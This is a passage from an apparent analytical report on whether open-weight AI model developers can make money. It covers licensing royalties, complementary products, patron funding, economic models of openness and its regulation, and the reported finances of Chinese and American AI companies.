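The cloud companies can also offer older Kimi models, whose licences do not require hosts to make a deal. *Introducing Kimi K2.6 in Microsoft Foundry* (Savage, 2026) announced K2.6 on Foundry in April, and AWS's *Moonshot AI* lists K2.5 and K2 Thinking. The companies can offer another developer's model instead, such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, whose licence lets a host earn any amount from it without paying. Wallstreetcn's article concludes that 30 per cent is probably the most a developer can ask while its model is ahead, and that Moonshot's bargaining position would weaken within months if a cheaper or less restricted model caught up.

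The licence gives Moonshot a legal claim against a host that takes its sales, which a permissive licence would not. But Interconnected points out that an American host that signs a contract with Moonshot is plainly doing business with a Chinese company, and the US government could restrict that more easily than a free download.

### Selling a complement

Two products are complements if people want more of one when the other becomes cheaper. AI models and the chips they run on are an example. Suppose a task needs $1 of computing and a $1 fee for the model. If the fee disappears, the task costs half as much, so customers will probably run more tasks and buy more computing. A chip maker might therefore develop a model and give it away.

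Whether a company profits from giving away a model to sell more of a complement, such as chips, depends largely on its share of the complement's market. If a chip maker spends $200 million on a free model, has 80 per cent of the chip market and keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales as gross profit, it gains 48 cents for each extra dollar that customers spend on chips of any make. The model must therefore increase total chip spending by about $417 million to cover its cost. With a market share of 20 per cent, the chip maker would gain only 12 cents per dollar, and total spending would have to rise by about $1,667 million.

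Rivals can't undercut a free model, but they can sell the products people use with it. For example, another chip maker can adapt the model to its own chips and win some of the extra demand. The company that paid for the model has to rely on whatever protects its main business, such as better chips or customers who find it hard to switch.

Cloud companies are in a similar position. Sacra notes that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent can distribute their models through their own clouds, business software and consumer apps. A company that already rents servers from Alibaba can add Qwen to its contract without dealing with another supplier. But if the weights are public and the licence is permissive, a competing cloud can offer Qwen too, so each cloud company would prefer that somebody else paid for the free models. Reuters reported in August that Alibaba was also seeking a share of revenue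 from major users of its new open model. It evidently did not want to rely only on the extra cloud business the model brought in.

The argument is weaker for advertising. A better model may improve Meta's apps or choose the advertisements in them more effectively, but a closed model could do the same. Meta loses few advertising sales by publishing the weights, because advertisers pay to reach its users. However, openness helps the advertising business only if it brings some further benefit, such as improvements from outside programmers or lower prices for any AI that Meta would buy from other companies.

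### Subsidy by a patron or parent

A donor, a rich parent company or an investor can act as a patron, paying for the work without needing customers to buy the model. Even if rival hosts took every sale, the laboratory could still pay its staff for as long as the patron kept funding it. OpenCog never found a patron on the scale Goertzel wanted, and OpenAI's donors gave far less than the founders had announced.

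Investors, unlike donors, expect their money back. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and in May 2026 it raised more than $2 billion from investors including the delivery company Meituan and the telephone company China Mobile. That was several times its annualised revenue at the time, based on the figures in Wallstreetcn's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. It then filed confidentially to sell shares in Hong Kong, hoping to raise $3 billion. This kind of funding lets a company sell below cost for years, but the company still has to work out how to make money from open models, because its shares are worth buying only if it eventually makes a profit.

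Openness may help to attract such investors. Interconnected reports that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and did so poorly that the company published the weights of later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot before programmers began using those models. K3 reached the front page of the New York Times, though its quality surely had much to do with that. Still, for a young company without a large sales force, free weights may be a cheap way to advertise to investors as well as customers.

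A backer's interests can also conflict with the lab's. Alibaba owns part of Moonshot, but it also sells Qwen, which competes with Moonshot's Kimi. Alibaba gains as a shareholder if Moonshot does well, but it may lose cloud customers to other companies that host Kimi.

### A worked example

The following invented figures compare a closed model with the same model under two open licences, one free for hosts and one that charges them a royalty. Let R be customers' total annual spending on the model, whoever hosts it. Outside hosts make a share s of these sales, and the developer makes the rest at a gross margin of m. The hosts pay the developer a royalty at rate r on their revenue. F is the developer's fixed cost for research, training and administration.

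Profit = R[(1 − s)m + s·r] − F

The developer keeps m of each dollar that customers spend with it and receives r for each dollar they spend with another host. Suppose R is $1,000 million, m is 50 per cent and F is $400 million. If the model is open, outside hosts make 70 per cent of the sales.

| | Closed model | Open, free for hosts | Open, 30% royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit on the developer's own sales | $500m | $150m | $150m |
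| Royalties from hosts | $0 | $0 | $210m |
| Fixed cost | $400m | $400m | $400m |
| Profit or loss | $100m profit | $250m loss | $40m loss |
| Total sales needed to break even | $800m | $2,667m | $1,111m |

The last row is the fixed cost of $400 million divided by what the developer keeps from an average dollar of total sales. With the royalty, the developer keeps 36 cents (15 from its own sales and 21 from the hosts' sales), so total sales must reach about $1,111 million to cover the fixed cost. Under the free licence, it keeps only the 15 cents, so total sales must reach about $2,667 million.

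The closed model would have earned $100 million, so the open model must earn at least that much, not just break even, for openness to pay off financially. With the royalty, total sales would have to reach about $1,389 million, which means openness would have to increase the market by 39 per cent. That is conceivable for a little-known developer, whose closed model might have sold far less than $1,000 million. With the free licence, total sales would have to reach about $3,333 million, more than triple the original market.

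The result also depends on how the royalty compares with the margin. If m were 30 per cent, the figure Sevilla and colleagues estimated for OpenAI in late 2025, the developer would earn 30 cents of each dollar customers spent, and lose $100 million overall, whether it hosted the model or collected the royalty. But a host with the same running costs would spend 70 cents of each dollar on inference, pay the other 30 cents to the developer and keep nothing. A 30 per cent royalty is possible only if hosts can run the model cheaply enough or charge enough for it.

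The example leaves out several things that could help the open developer. Outsiders might find faults or write software that reduces its costs, and it might earn money from support or a complement. The example also makes openness look better than it is by keeping m at 50 per cent in all three cases, although hosts with no training costs would probably force prices down. There was little sign of this with K3 in the summer of 2026, when most hosts charged about the same as Moonshot. Wallstreetcn's article described this as surprising for companies with different costs, but gave no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price. If the hosts were paying royalties, they would have had less room to undercut Moonshot.

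The most serious omission is that prices fall. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 had cost in July (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, so open developers have to match closed competitors' prices as well as one another's.

Suppose that every price in the example fell by a third while usage and running costs stayed the same. Sales would drop to $667 million, and the gross margin would fall from 50 to 25 per cent. The closed developer would lose $233 million. The open developer would lose $350 million with a free licence, or $210 million with the royalty if its hosts kept paying it. But the hosts would be losing money too, because they would collect $467 million, spend $350 million on inference and owe $140 million in royalties. They would have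 to negotiate a lower rate or drop the model.

If the cost of running the model also fell by a third, the closed developer's loss would be only $67 million, and a 50 per cent increase in usage would restore its original profit. That much growth is quite possible in such a young market, but it has to come quickly. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October, so each of the first three had only about three months to earn money before the company replaced it.

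## When does economic theory say openness pays?

Economists asked why anyone would give software away long before companies gave away AI models. In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2000) argued that volunteers contribute largely to help their careers, because work on a public program can show their skill to other programmers, employers and investors. They also argued that a company gains from releasing a program if the release raises its profit from a complementary product by more than the profit it gives up on the program. The incentive is strongest for a company that is too small to compete or has fallen far behind, since it has little profit to give up. This test applies to AI models too. The argument about volunteers applies less well, because volunteers cannot supply the computing power. Later economists modelled competition between open and proprietary programs.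 Zhu and Zhou (2012), for example, examined how the cost of switching between them affects prices and profits. Switching costs are also central to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026), which models the AI market.

### A developer, a customer and a later rival

Xu and colleagues model two periods. In the first, one developer offers an AI model to one customer, a company that adapts it into an application such as a coding assistant. In the second, a rival developer offers a model of similar quality, and the customer can stay or switch.

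The developer first chooses a fee and a level of openness. The fee, w, is what the customer pays for each unit of use, and is either high or low. Openness, x, ranges from zero to a fixed maximum and covers everything that makes the model easier to adapt, including access to the weights, documentation, software tools and a permissive licence. A developer can therefore raise x somewhat without publishing the weights.

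The customer then decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. People use a better application more, and in the model their use equals Q. The customer earns v from each unit of use and pays the fee out of it. It also pays for the adaptation, and c sets how expensive that is:

Customer's profit = (v − w)Q − cQ²/(1 + x)

Doubling the effort quadruples the cost of adaptation, while more openness reduces it. The most profitable level of effort in the first period is

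Q₁ = (1 + x)(v − w)/(2c)

so the customer does more with the model if the fee is lower or the model is more open. Much of the cost is engineers' time. Xu and colleagues cite a project that adapted a small Llama model to choose headlines. Two hours of computing cost about $3, but the researchers rated the effort of implementing it as high.

### Why the customer stays or leaves

By the second period, the customer has learned how the first developer's model behaves, where it fails and how to test it. This experience makes further work on that model cheaper, and k measures how strong the effect is. But the developer's earlier disclosures also make the rival's model cheaper to adapt. For instance, DeepSeek based one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so a company that had set up training software for Qwen could reuse much of it.

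The two costs of adaptation in the second period are

Staying: cQ²/[(1 + kQ₁)(1 + x₂)]

Switching: cQ²/[(1 + x)(1 + x_R)]

where x₂ and x_R are the openness of the first developer's model and the rival's model in that period. Both developers choose the maximum, because there is no third period in which disclosure could help a competitor. The rival charges the low fee by assumption, and the first developer has to match it. The only remaining differences are the customer's experience and the first developer's earlier disclosures, so the customer stays if

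kQ₁ ≥ x

More openness raises both sides of this condition. It encourages use, which builds experience, but it also helps the rival, and over the range that Xu and colleagues study the second effect grows faster. Replacing Q₁ with the earlier expression gives the greatest openness at which the developer can still keep its customer:

Highest x = k(v − w)/[2c − k(v − w)]

This limit is higher when the first-period fee is low, because the customer uses the model more and learns more about it.

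### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

At any given fee, extra openness increases the developer's profit until it tips the customer towards the rival. The developer should therefore go right up to the limit or, if it is going to lose the customer anyway, open the model completely. That leaves three strategies:

- Harvest combines a high fee with full openness. The developer earns as much as it can in the first period, and then the customer leaves.
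- Defend combines a high fee with restricted openness, and the customer stays.
- Dominate combines a low fee with partial openness. The customer stays, and the developer can disclose more than under Defend.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, v is 5, c is 1, the two fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and the maximum openness is 1.5. The table applies the formulas to three strengths of learning and gives the developer's total profit over both periods, in arbitrary units.

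| Learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Best strategy and its openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | Harvest, 1.50 |
| 0.22 | 7.81 | 8.19 | 7.80 | Defend, 0.38 |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | 9.49 | Dominate, 1.41 |

Harvest always earns the same amount because the customer leaves before its experience can matter. When k is 0.10, the developer could keep the customer at the high fee only by cutting openness from 1.5 to 0.14. It would then earn 3.57 in the first period instead of 7.81, and only 3.21 in the second, so it earns more by letting the customer go.

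As learning gets stronger, openness falls and then rises. Once k passes 0.192, it becomes worthwhile to keep the customer, so the developer switches to Defend and cuts openness from 1.5 to 0.32. As k rises further, the developer can disclose slightly more without losing the customer, and openness reaches 0.42. At a k of 0.237, the developer switches to Dominate and openness jumps to 1.14. At a k of 0.26, the developer earns only 2.71 in the first period, but the low fee gives the customer so much experience that the developer earns 6.78 in the second. With other numbers, one or more of the strategies may never be the best.

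In this economic model, full openness suits a developer that expects to lose its customer, and a fairly high degree of openness suits one whose customer has become very attached to its AI model. A developer between these extremes has the most reason to limit openness. Nobody has estimated k for this economic model, so it is hard to tell which position a real company is in. Cheap, open AI models with loyal customers would fit Dominate, but Xu and colleagues point out that good marketing or a better AI model could produce the same pattern. They suggest giving teams different amounts of experience with one AI model, then measuring the cost of adapting that model or a rival's to the same standard.

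### The openness trap

If a government requires full openness, nothing changes under Harvest. A developer using Defend opens its model, keeps its high fee and loses the customer in the second period. Total welfare, the sum of everyone's profits and the benefit to the application's users, goes up because adaptation becomes cheaper in both periods.

A developer using Dominate reacts differently. It had been charging a low fee to build up the customer's experience, but with full openness it will lose the customer whatever it charges, so it raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. If k is 0.26, the customer's effort in the first period drops from 5.42 to 3.13, even though the model is easier to adapt. Effort in the second period rises only from 13.55 to 14.06. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, so total welfare falls about 3 per cent, from 158.7 to 154.2. Xu and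 colleagues call this an openness trap.

In this example, the trap causes a loss only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267. At a k of 0.25, the developer would also have chosen Dominate, but the same rule would raise welfare from 145.4 to 154.2. The upper figure, 0.267, is the limit of the range Xu and colleagues study. Above it, a developer charging the low fee could open its model completely and still keep the customer, so the rule would no longer force it to give up.

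Small changes to the assumptions can remove the trap. In the basic model, none of the customer's experience helps it with the rival's model. If a little of it does, the customer is harder for the first developer to keep, and Dominate becomes less attractive. In the example, the trap disappears if k for the rival's model is 0.005 instead of zero, which is less than 2 per cent of the highest value allowed for the first developer's own model. Much of what an application company learns, such as what its users want and how to check answers, would presumably help with any model.

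The trap also depends on how useful the disclosures are to someone adapting the rival's model. In the example, it cannot occur if they are at most two-thirds as useful with the rival's model as with the developer's own. The rule's effect on welfare also depends on the customer's other costs per unit of use. In a variant with a high fee of 2.25 and a k of 0.26, the rule lowers welfare if those costs are zero but raises it if they are 0.25, a twentieth of the customer's revenue.

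Xu and colleagues also consider a rival that has to pay to enter the market. If entry is cheap, an openness mandate is somewhat more likely to do harm, because it can bring in a rival whose entry cost counts against welfare. If entry is moderately expensive, the developer may restrict openness to keep the rival out and then charge a monopoly price. In the paper's example, forcing the developer to open its model then raises welfare. If entry is too expensive for any rival, the developer chooses to open its model fully, because no rival can benefit from what it discloses.

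The trap is therefore a good reason to ask how prices would respond to a disclosure rule, but it isn't enough to predict that such a rule would do harm.

A subsidy can produce a similar response. Suppose the low fee is 0.8, k is 0.185 and the government pays the customer 0.5 for each unit of use. The subsidy makes immediate income more attractive to the developer, which switches from Dominate to Defend and raises its fee to 2.5. The customer then pays 2.0 after the subsidy, instead of 0.8 without it. Openness falls from 0.64 to 0.38, and welfare falls even before the cost of the subsidy is counted. This reversal also occurs only in a narrow range of k, from about 0.180 to 0.187.

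If the developer buys the customer, it no longer charges a fee and can keep the application from switching to another AI model. In this version of the economic model, the combined company chooses full openness. This resembles giving away an AI model to sell a complement, except that the application has no competitors.

### When openness reduces what a developer can charge

Xu and colleagues assume that customers keep paying the developer for access, however open the model is. This leaves out customers who run the weights themselves and hosts that sell access to the same model, which favours Harvest. Suppose that full openness means publishing the weights, that Defend means withholding them, and that fees and total use stay the same. When k is 0.10, Harvest beats Defend by 7.81 to 6.79, so the developer would prefer Defend if outside hosts took more than about 13 per cent of its first-period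 sales, which they could easily do under a permissive licence.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that openness directly reduces what a developer can charge. It adapts the fine-tuning game, an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari in which a generalist developer supplies a base model, a specialist improves it for a particular field, and the two bargain over how to divide the revenue. The paper adds a choice of openness and a regulator, who sets an openness threshold and a penalty for any model that falls below it.

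Let a be the base model's performance and b its performance after the specialist's work. Revenue equals b. Openness, y, runs from 0 to 1. The developer receives an agreed share d of revenue and gains reputation worth e from openness. Running the model costs g.

Developer's payoff = [ey + d(1 − y)]b − ay − g(1 − y)b − any penalty

Specialist's payoff = [1 − d(1 − y)]b − (b − a)²/y − gyb

As y rises, the developer loses its share of revenue and gains some reputation. It also passes the running costs to the specialist, who finds the model cheaper to improve.

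Without regulation, a developer with a strong base model tends to keep it closed because it can earn plenty without the specialist's help. A developer with a weaker model may open it partly, to encourage improvements that increase the revenue it shares with the specialist. The cost of documenting and releasing the model safely, ay, strengthens this pattern. For a fully open model, this cost equals all the revenue the base model could earn unimproved, which seems very high, since a developer can upload a finished model cheaply. If the cost were lower, the developer would open its model more readily, but it would still keep a sufficiently strong model closed if its share of revenue, after running costs, were worth more than the reputation gained by opening it.

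Qiu and colleagues support the pattern with a comparison of 15 older models, in which the models people preferred in head-to-head tests tended to have more closed components. Pythia, with no closed components, scored 893, while Gemini, with 92 per cent of its components closed, scored 1,380. But the same pattern would appear if rich companies both built better models and had more sales to protect.

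### A threshold and a penalty

Regulation can have three main effects in this second model. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the developer keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off without increasing openness. If the base model is strong, an effective rule makes the developer open it and shifts income from the developer to the specialist, who improves the model further. If the base model is weak, an effective rule can benefit both companies, as in the paper's example where a is 0.1, e is 0.1 and g is 0.05.

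| | No regulation | Threshold 0.6, penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Almost 0 | 0.6 |
| Share agreed in bargaining (d) | 53% | 97% |
| Share received after openness, d(1 − y) | 53% | 39% |
| Performance after the specialist's work | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

Even without a regulator, the developer and the specialist would both have gained from this openness, but they could not rely on each other to arrange it. If the specialist agreed to give the developer 97 per cent of the revenue, the developer would do best to keep the model closed. Revenue would then be small, and the specialist would get almost nothing. The penalty makes opening the model after the bargain more profitable for the developer than keeping it closed, so the specialist can safely agree. A contract that required the developer to open its model might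 have the same effect.

The paper's general formula for the smallest penalty that works is less reliable than this example. It uses the same performance for open and closed models, although the specialist can improve the model only if it is open. With the figures for the regulated case, the formula gives a minimum penalty of about 0.2, but a direct comparison of the developer's payoffs gives about 0.035.

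Partial openness may also do harm. Qiu and colleagues report that a 2024 draft by Xu and colleagues considered several specialists who enter the market one after another. At intermediate levels of openness, early specialists held back improvements to stay ahead of later ones. The models ended up worse, and developers, specialists and users all did worse than with no openness. That draft took the level of openness as given. The November 2026 version has one customer, who considers only its current profit when choosing its effort, so it has no reason to hold back. The earlier finding depends on companies expecting their improvements to help competitors, so it does not apply to partial openness in general.

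### Who pays for the next model?

Both papers start with a finished base model. Xu and colleagues hold its quality fixed and leave out research and development, so their economic model cannot show whether openness would pay for work at the frontier. A profit of 7.81 or 9.49 has to cover all the costs they leave out, including the next training run.

This also limits what their welfare results can show. Suppose the next model would cost 8. When k is 0.22, a developer using Defend earns 8.19 and could afford it. A rule requiring full openness would raise welfare over the two periods but cut the developer's profit to 7.81, too little to fund the next model. The welfare calculation would include the gain from cheaper adaptation but not the loss of that model. It would also exclude any benefit to other developers if the disclosures made their research cheaper. Including research could therefore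 make the rule look better or worse.

In the basic fine-tuning game, the developer chooses how good a base model to build. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, building a base model of performance a costs the developer a², and fine-tuning it to performance b costs the specialist (b − a)². If revenue equals b and the developer receives a share d, the developer does best by building a base model of performance d/2. With half the revenue, it builds a model of performance 0.25 and spends 0.0625. If its share is only 15 per cent, performance drops to 0.075 and spending falls by 91 per cent, to about 0.0056.

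The finished product performs equally well in both cases, at 0.5, because the specialist does more when the developer does less. This follows from the assumption that a specialist can replace the developer's work at the same cost. That may be reasonable for a modest improvement in one field, but a company that adapts models for hospitals or law firms probably could not make up for a frontier training run that never took place.

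## Are open-model companies making money?

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that publish the weights of their main models, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and now have to report their financial results. In the first half of 2026, each company's loss was more than twice its revenue. Moonshot and DeepSeek are private, and much less is known about their finances. The table compares all four with Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models.

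The losses for Zhipu and MiniMax are adjusted to exclude staff pay in shares and changes in the value of certain financial instruments. Run-rate revenue has its own column because it is a projection, not money a company has earned. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Company | Revenue earned | Loss | Gross margin | Run-rate revenue | Main source of income | Closed models too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
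| Zhipu (Z.AI) | RMB 954m ($142m), Jan–June 2026 | RMB 1.96bn ($290m), adjusted | 26% | $1.6bn, August 2026 | Paid API access (86%) | Yes, some |
| MiniMax | $117m, Jan–June 2026 | $293m, adjusted | 18% | Over $800m, August 2026 | API and business services (63%), consumer apps (37%) | Yes, some |
| Moonshot | – | – | – | Over $300m, June 2026 | API access and subscriptions | Briefly, before releasing weights |
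| DeepSeek | RMB 475m ($71m), Jan–July 2026, from a press report | – | – | – | API access | No |
| Anthropic | $17bn, July–Sept 2026 | $567m, operating | – | – | API access and subscriptions | Closed only |
| OpenAI | $13.1bn, 2025 | – | About 30%, late 2025 (estimate) | Over $20bn, end of 2025 | Subscriptions and API access | Mostly closed |

Zhipu and MiniMax report revenue by type of service, not by whether the model is open. Zhipu kept its 2024 flagship, GLM-4-Plus, closed, as MiniMax did with its earlier video models. Both companies also release important models openly, but their results don't show how a purely open business would perform.

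### Zhipu

In the first half of 2026, Zhipu earned 86 per cent of its revenue from its API. A year earlier, it earned 85 per cent by installing models on customers' own machines, mostly for state-owned companies, banks and government agencies. Its half-year revenue grew fivefold to RMB 954 million, more than the RMB 724 million it earned in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss*.

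Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) attributes Zhipu's revenue growth mainly to programming. A coding tool reads files, edits them, runs the program and tries again, so it uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. By the end of August, Zhipu's customers were using over 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year. Zhipu also received about twice as much per token, though some of that increase may have come from customers choosing more expensive models. Meanwhile, the cost of processing each token fell by 80 per cent.

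These changes raised the API business's gross margin from –0.4 per cent to 24.6 per cent, giving it a modest profit before research and overheads. Zhipu's overall margin still fell from 50 to 26 per cent, because installation had been much more profitable. Customers who install a model supply their own computers, whereas Zhipu pays for the computing behind its API.

Zhipu spent RMB 2.13 billion on research and development, more than eight times its gross profit of RMB 252 million. Gross profit grew by about RMB 160 million from a year earlier, while research spending grew by about RMB 540 million. Zhipu's adjusted loss per yuan of revenue fell from 9.2 yuan to 2.1, but its total adjusted loss rose from RMB 1.75 billion to RMB 1.96 billion. Revenue was 29 per cent below the RMB 1.35 billion forecast given in JRJ's *智谱上半年营收9.539亿元 同比增长约400%* (2026), though the operating loss was smaller than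 expected.

Sales then grew much faster. Zhipu calculated its $1.6 billion run-rate by multiplying August's revenue by twelve, so its revenue that month must have been about RMB 900 million, almost as much as in the previous half-year. With a gross margin of 26 per cent, Zhipu would need annual sales of about $2.4 billion to cover research spending at the first-half rate. The August run-rate was about two-thirds of that.

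This estimate is favourable to Zhipu because it leaves out marketing and administration and assumes that research spending will stop growing. The margin could also change. In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash, which costs customers about a tenth as much as GLM-5.3 and could attract a lot of use without adding much gross profit.

### MiniMax

MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumer apps until 2026, when API access and other business services overtook them. Its net loss fell by 11 per cent to $358 million in the first half of that year, but its adjusted loss more than doubled to $293 million.

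The two figures moved in opposite directions because of MiniMax's preferred shares. Before the listing, investors could convert these into ordinary shares or have the company buy them back, so MiniMax had to record them as debt. As the shares rose in value, the debt grew on paper, which added $254 million to the loss for the first half of 2025. The listing turned them into ordinary shares, and most of this accounting loss disappeared. The adjusted figure is therefore a better guide to the cost of running the business.

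MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development, about two and a half times its revenue, according to 卜 in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. Its gross margin rose from 12 to 18 per cent over the year, but that left only $21 million in gross profit to pay for the research.

Earlier figures made the API business look much more profitable. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) reports that MiniMax's API and enterprise services had a gross margin of 69 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, against 23 per cent for the whole company, so consumer apps must have had a margin of only about 4 or 5 per cent. If the consumer margin stayed the same, the margin on business services must have fallen to about 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, close to that of Zhipu's API. MiniMax may have cut prices to grow, or its new customers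 may have needed more expensive computing.

In August, MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, said the company's annualized revenue was above $800 million, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue*. At its first-half gross margin, MiniMax would need about $3.3 billion a year in sales, four times the August figure, to cover its research spending. Yan expected the next model, M3.1, to cost a third as much to run as M3 did at launch. That would help a great deal unless MiniMax had to pass all the savings on to customers.

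### Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral

Moonshot's ARR passed $100 million in early March 2026 and $300 million in mid-June, before it released K3. Wallstreetcn points out that companies use "ARR" both for run-rate revenue and for recurring revenue such as subscriptions. If Moonshot's figure is run-rate revenue, the company was bringing in about $25 million in revenue a month in June. A brief DoNews item, *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元*, gave an expected ARR of $1 billion by the end of the year.

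Moonshot filed its listing application confidentially, without a public prospectus. JRJ's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (October 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Moonshot planned to list in the first quarter of 2027 and raise up to $5 billion. Its last private funding round had valued it at about $50 billion, or 50 times the revenue run-rate it hoped to reach by December. Investors must therefore expect much higher sales and, eventually, large profits. But without figures for Moonshot's costs, outsiders can't tell how close it is to breaking even.

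DeepSeek's revenue was about RMB 475 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. The figure comes from The Information, a technology news site, as reported by Wallstreetcn. That is about $10 million a month, a small amount for one of the world's best-known AI developers.

For years, DeepSeek did not need that income because its early research was paid for by High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models and through which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made money. DeepSeek could therefore publish models under permissive licences and keep its prices low without first showing investors it could make a profit. By September 2026, the company was worth around $74 billion, according to China Money Network.

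DeepSeek's costs are harder to estimate. China Innovation Watch gives the reported cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model as $6 million, but that figure covers only the final training run, not staff or the experiments that led to the design. It is therefore little help in judging whether DeepSeek makes a profit.

The French company Mistral publishes the weights of some models and sells access to others that it keeps closed. In September 2025, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral. This shows that a partly open developer outside China can attract a rich backer, but it does not show whether Mistral's revenue from customers covers its costs.

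### Closed companies lose money too

In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter. It had made an operating profit in the previous quarter, and it blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The loss was about 3 per cent of revenue, compared with 225 per cent for Zhipu, which had an operating loss of RMB 2.15 billion.

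Anthropic lost more money than Zhipu, but its monthly revenue was about 240 times as large. Anthropic could pay for nearly all its research and other operating costs from sales, while Zhipu needed investors to cover most of its costs.

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that in late 2025, OpenAI's revenue barely covered its costs excluding research. In the months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much per month on research and development as Zhipu did in the first half of 2026.

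OpenAI's gross margin was about 30 per cent, not much higher than Zhipu's 26 per cent. The companies may calculate margins differently, but the similarity suggests that an open developer can earn about as much as a closed one on each dollar customers spend with it. Gross margin does not reflect the main disadvantage of openness, which is losing sales to other hosts, so a developer could have a healthy margin but only a very small share of the market for its own model.

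### Why heavy use brings in little money

In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56 per cent of the tokens that passed through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects applications to many models. They accounted for only 14 per cent of estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). On average, a token from a closed model therefore cost 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model.

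Much of the difference may come from the work customers give each model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that businesses use cheaper models for summaries, simple coding and customer service, and keep expensive models for harder problems. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that models good enough for many routine tasks can cost up to 50 times less. A million tokens used to sort invoices may be worth less to a company than a million used to find a serious fault in its software.

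Vercel's data leave out people who run models on their own computers, subscribers to products such as ChatGPT, and companies that buy directly from a developer. The share of tokens going to open models rose from 36 to 56 per cent between July and August, so a few large applications may have had a big effect on the data. The spending figures are estimates, not totals from customers' bills.

The developers received less than even the 14 per cent, because that figure includes payments to other hosts. Suppose customers spent $100 through the gateway, $14 of it on open models. If outside hosts made 70 per cent of the open-model sales and paid no royalties, the developers would receive $4.20 and would still have to pay for their own inference. Royalties would raise that amount. DoNews' *AI变天，Kimi怎么补齐“月之暗面”？* (2026) reports that Amazon began offering K3 on 18 September under a revenue-sharing agreement,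 but does not give the rate. Moonshot has therefore got at least one of the three largest cloud companies to pay.

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a developer whose models are popular but bring in little money. Mozilla reports that on 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google as the developer with the most requests on the OpenRouter marketplace, a position Google had held for 51 weeks. But DeepSeek had earned only about $10 million a month up to the end of July, while Zhipu earned over $130 million in August. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August had open weights. However, OpenRouter's customers are developers who can easily switch to a cheaper model, so its rankings probably overstate how popular open models are with large companies that sign yearly contracts.

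### When demand exceeds computing power

A developer also needs enough chips to serve the customers it attracts. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on the evening of 19 July 2026, shortly after releasing K3, according to TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*. Requests over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached its computing capacity, which it reserved for existing customers. Moonshot therefore could not turn all the interest in K3 into sales.

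A commentary on Huxiu estimated that running one copy of K3 takes at least 64 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which together cost more than RMB 10 million. Serving millions of people takes many more chips, and American export controls make them particularly hard for Chinese companies to buy. The commentary reported that demand for AI computing in China grew by 417 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, while supply grew by only 128 per cent.

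Subscriptions make the shortage worse. Moonshot's cheapest paid plan costs 59 yuan a month, and the commentary estimated that a very heavy user might use more than 59 yuan's worth of computing in a day. Such a customer increases both Moonshot's revenue and its losses. It made sense for Moonshot to favour business customers who pay per token, since their payments rise with their use.

Closed developers have the same problem with heavy subscribers and also run short of chips. But when they turn customers away, they do not lose them to other hosts of the same model.

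### From trying a model to relying on it

Many developers try open models without putting them into a finished product. Mozilla's 2026 survey with the research firm SlashData found that 79 per cent of respondents used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. But open models made it into working products or services 12 percentage points less often than closed models.

Only 17 per cent of respondents said that open models did not perform well enough. More cited security and legal compliance (26 per cent), maintenance (24 per cent), difficult deployment (23 per cent) or a lack of specialist support (22 per cent). Larger companies got closed models into production more easily than smaller ones did, but had no such advantage with open models. Mozilla concludes that better tools would help more than bigger budgets.

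That conclusion is plausible, since the makers of closed models usually sell them as a finished service, with security certificates and privacy terms that a bank or hospital can check. A company that downloads an open model's weights has to arrange all this itself or pay a host. Open-model companies may be able to make money by handling this for customers. On 10 September, Moonshot announced a programme with five companies that install computer systems, in which engineers work directly with customers to put Moonshot's models into use. But Moonshot earns money from that work only if it gets a share of the fees.

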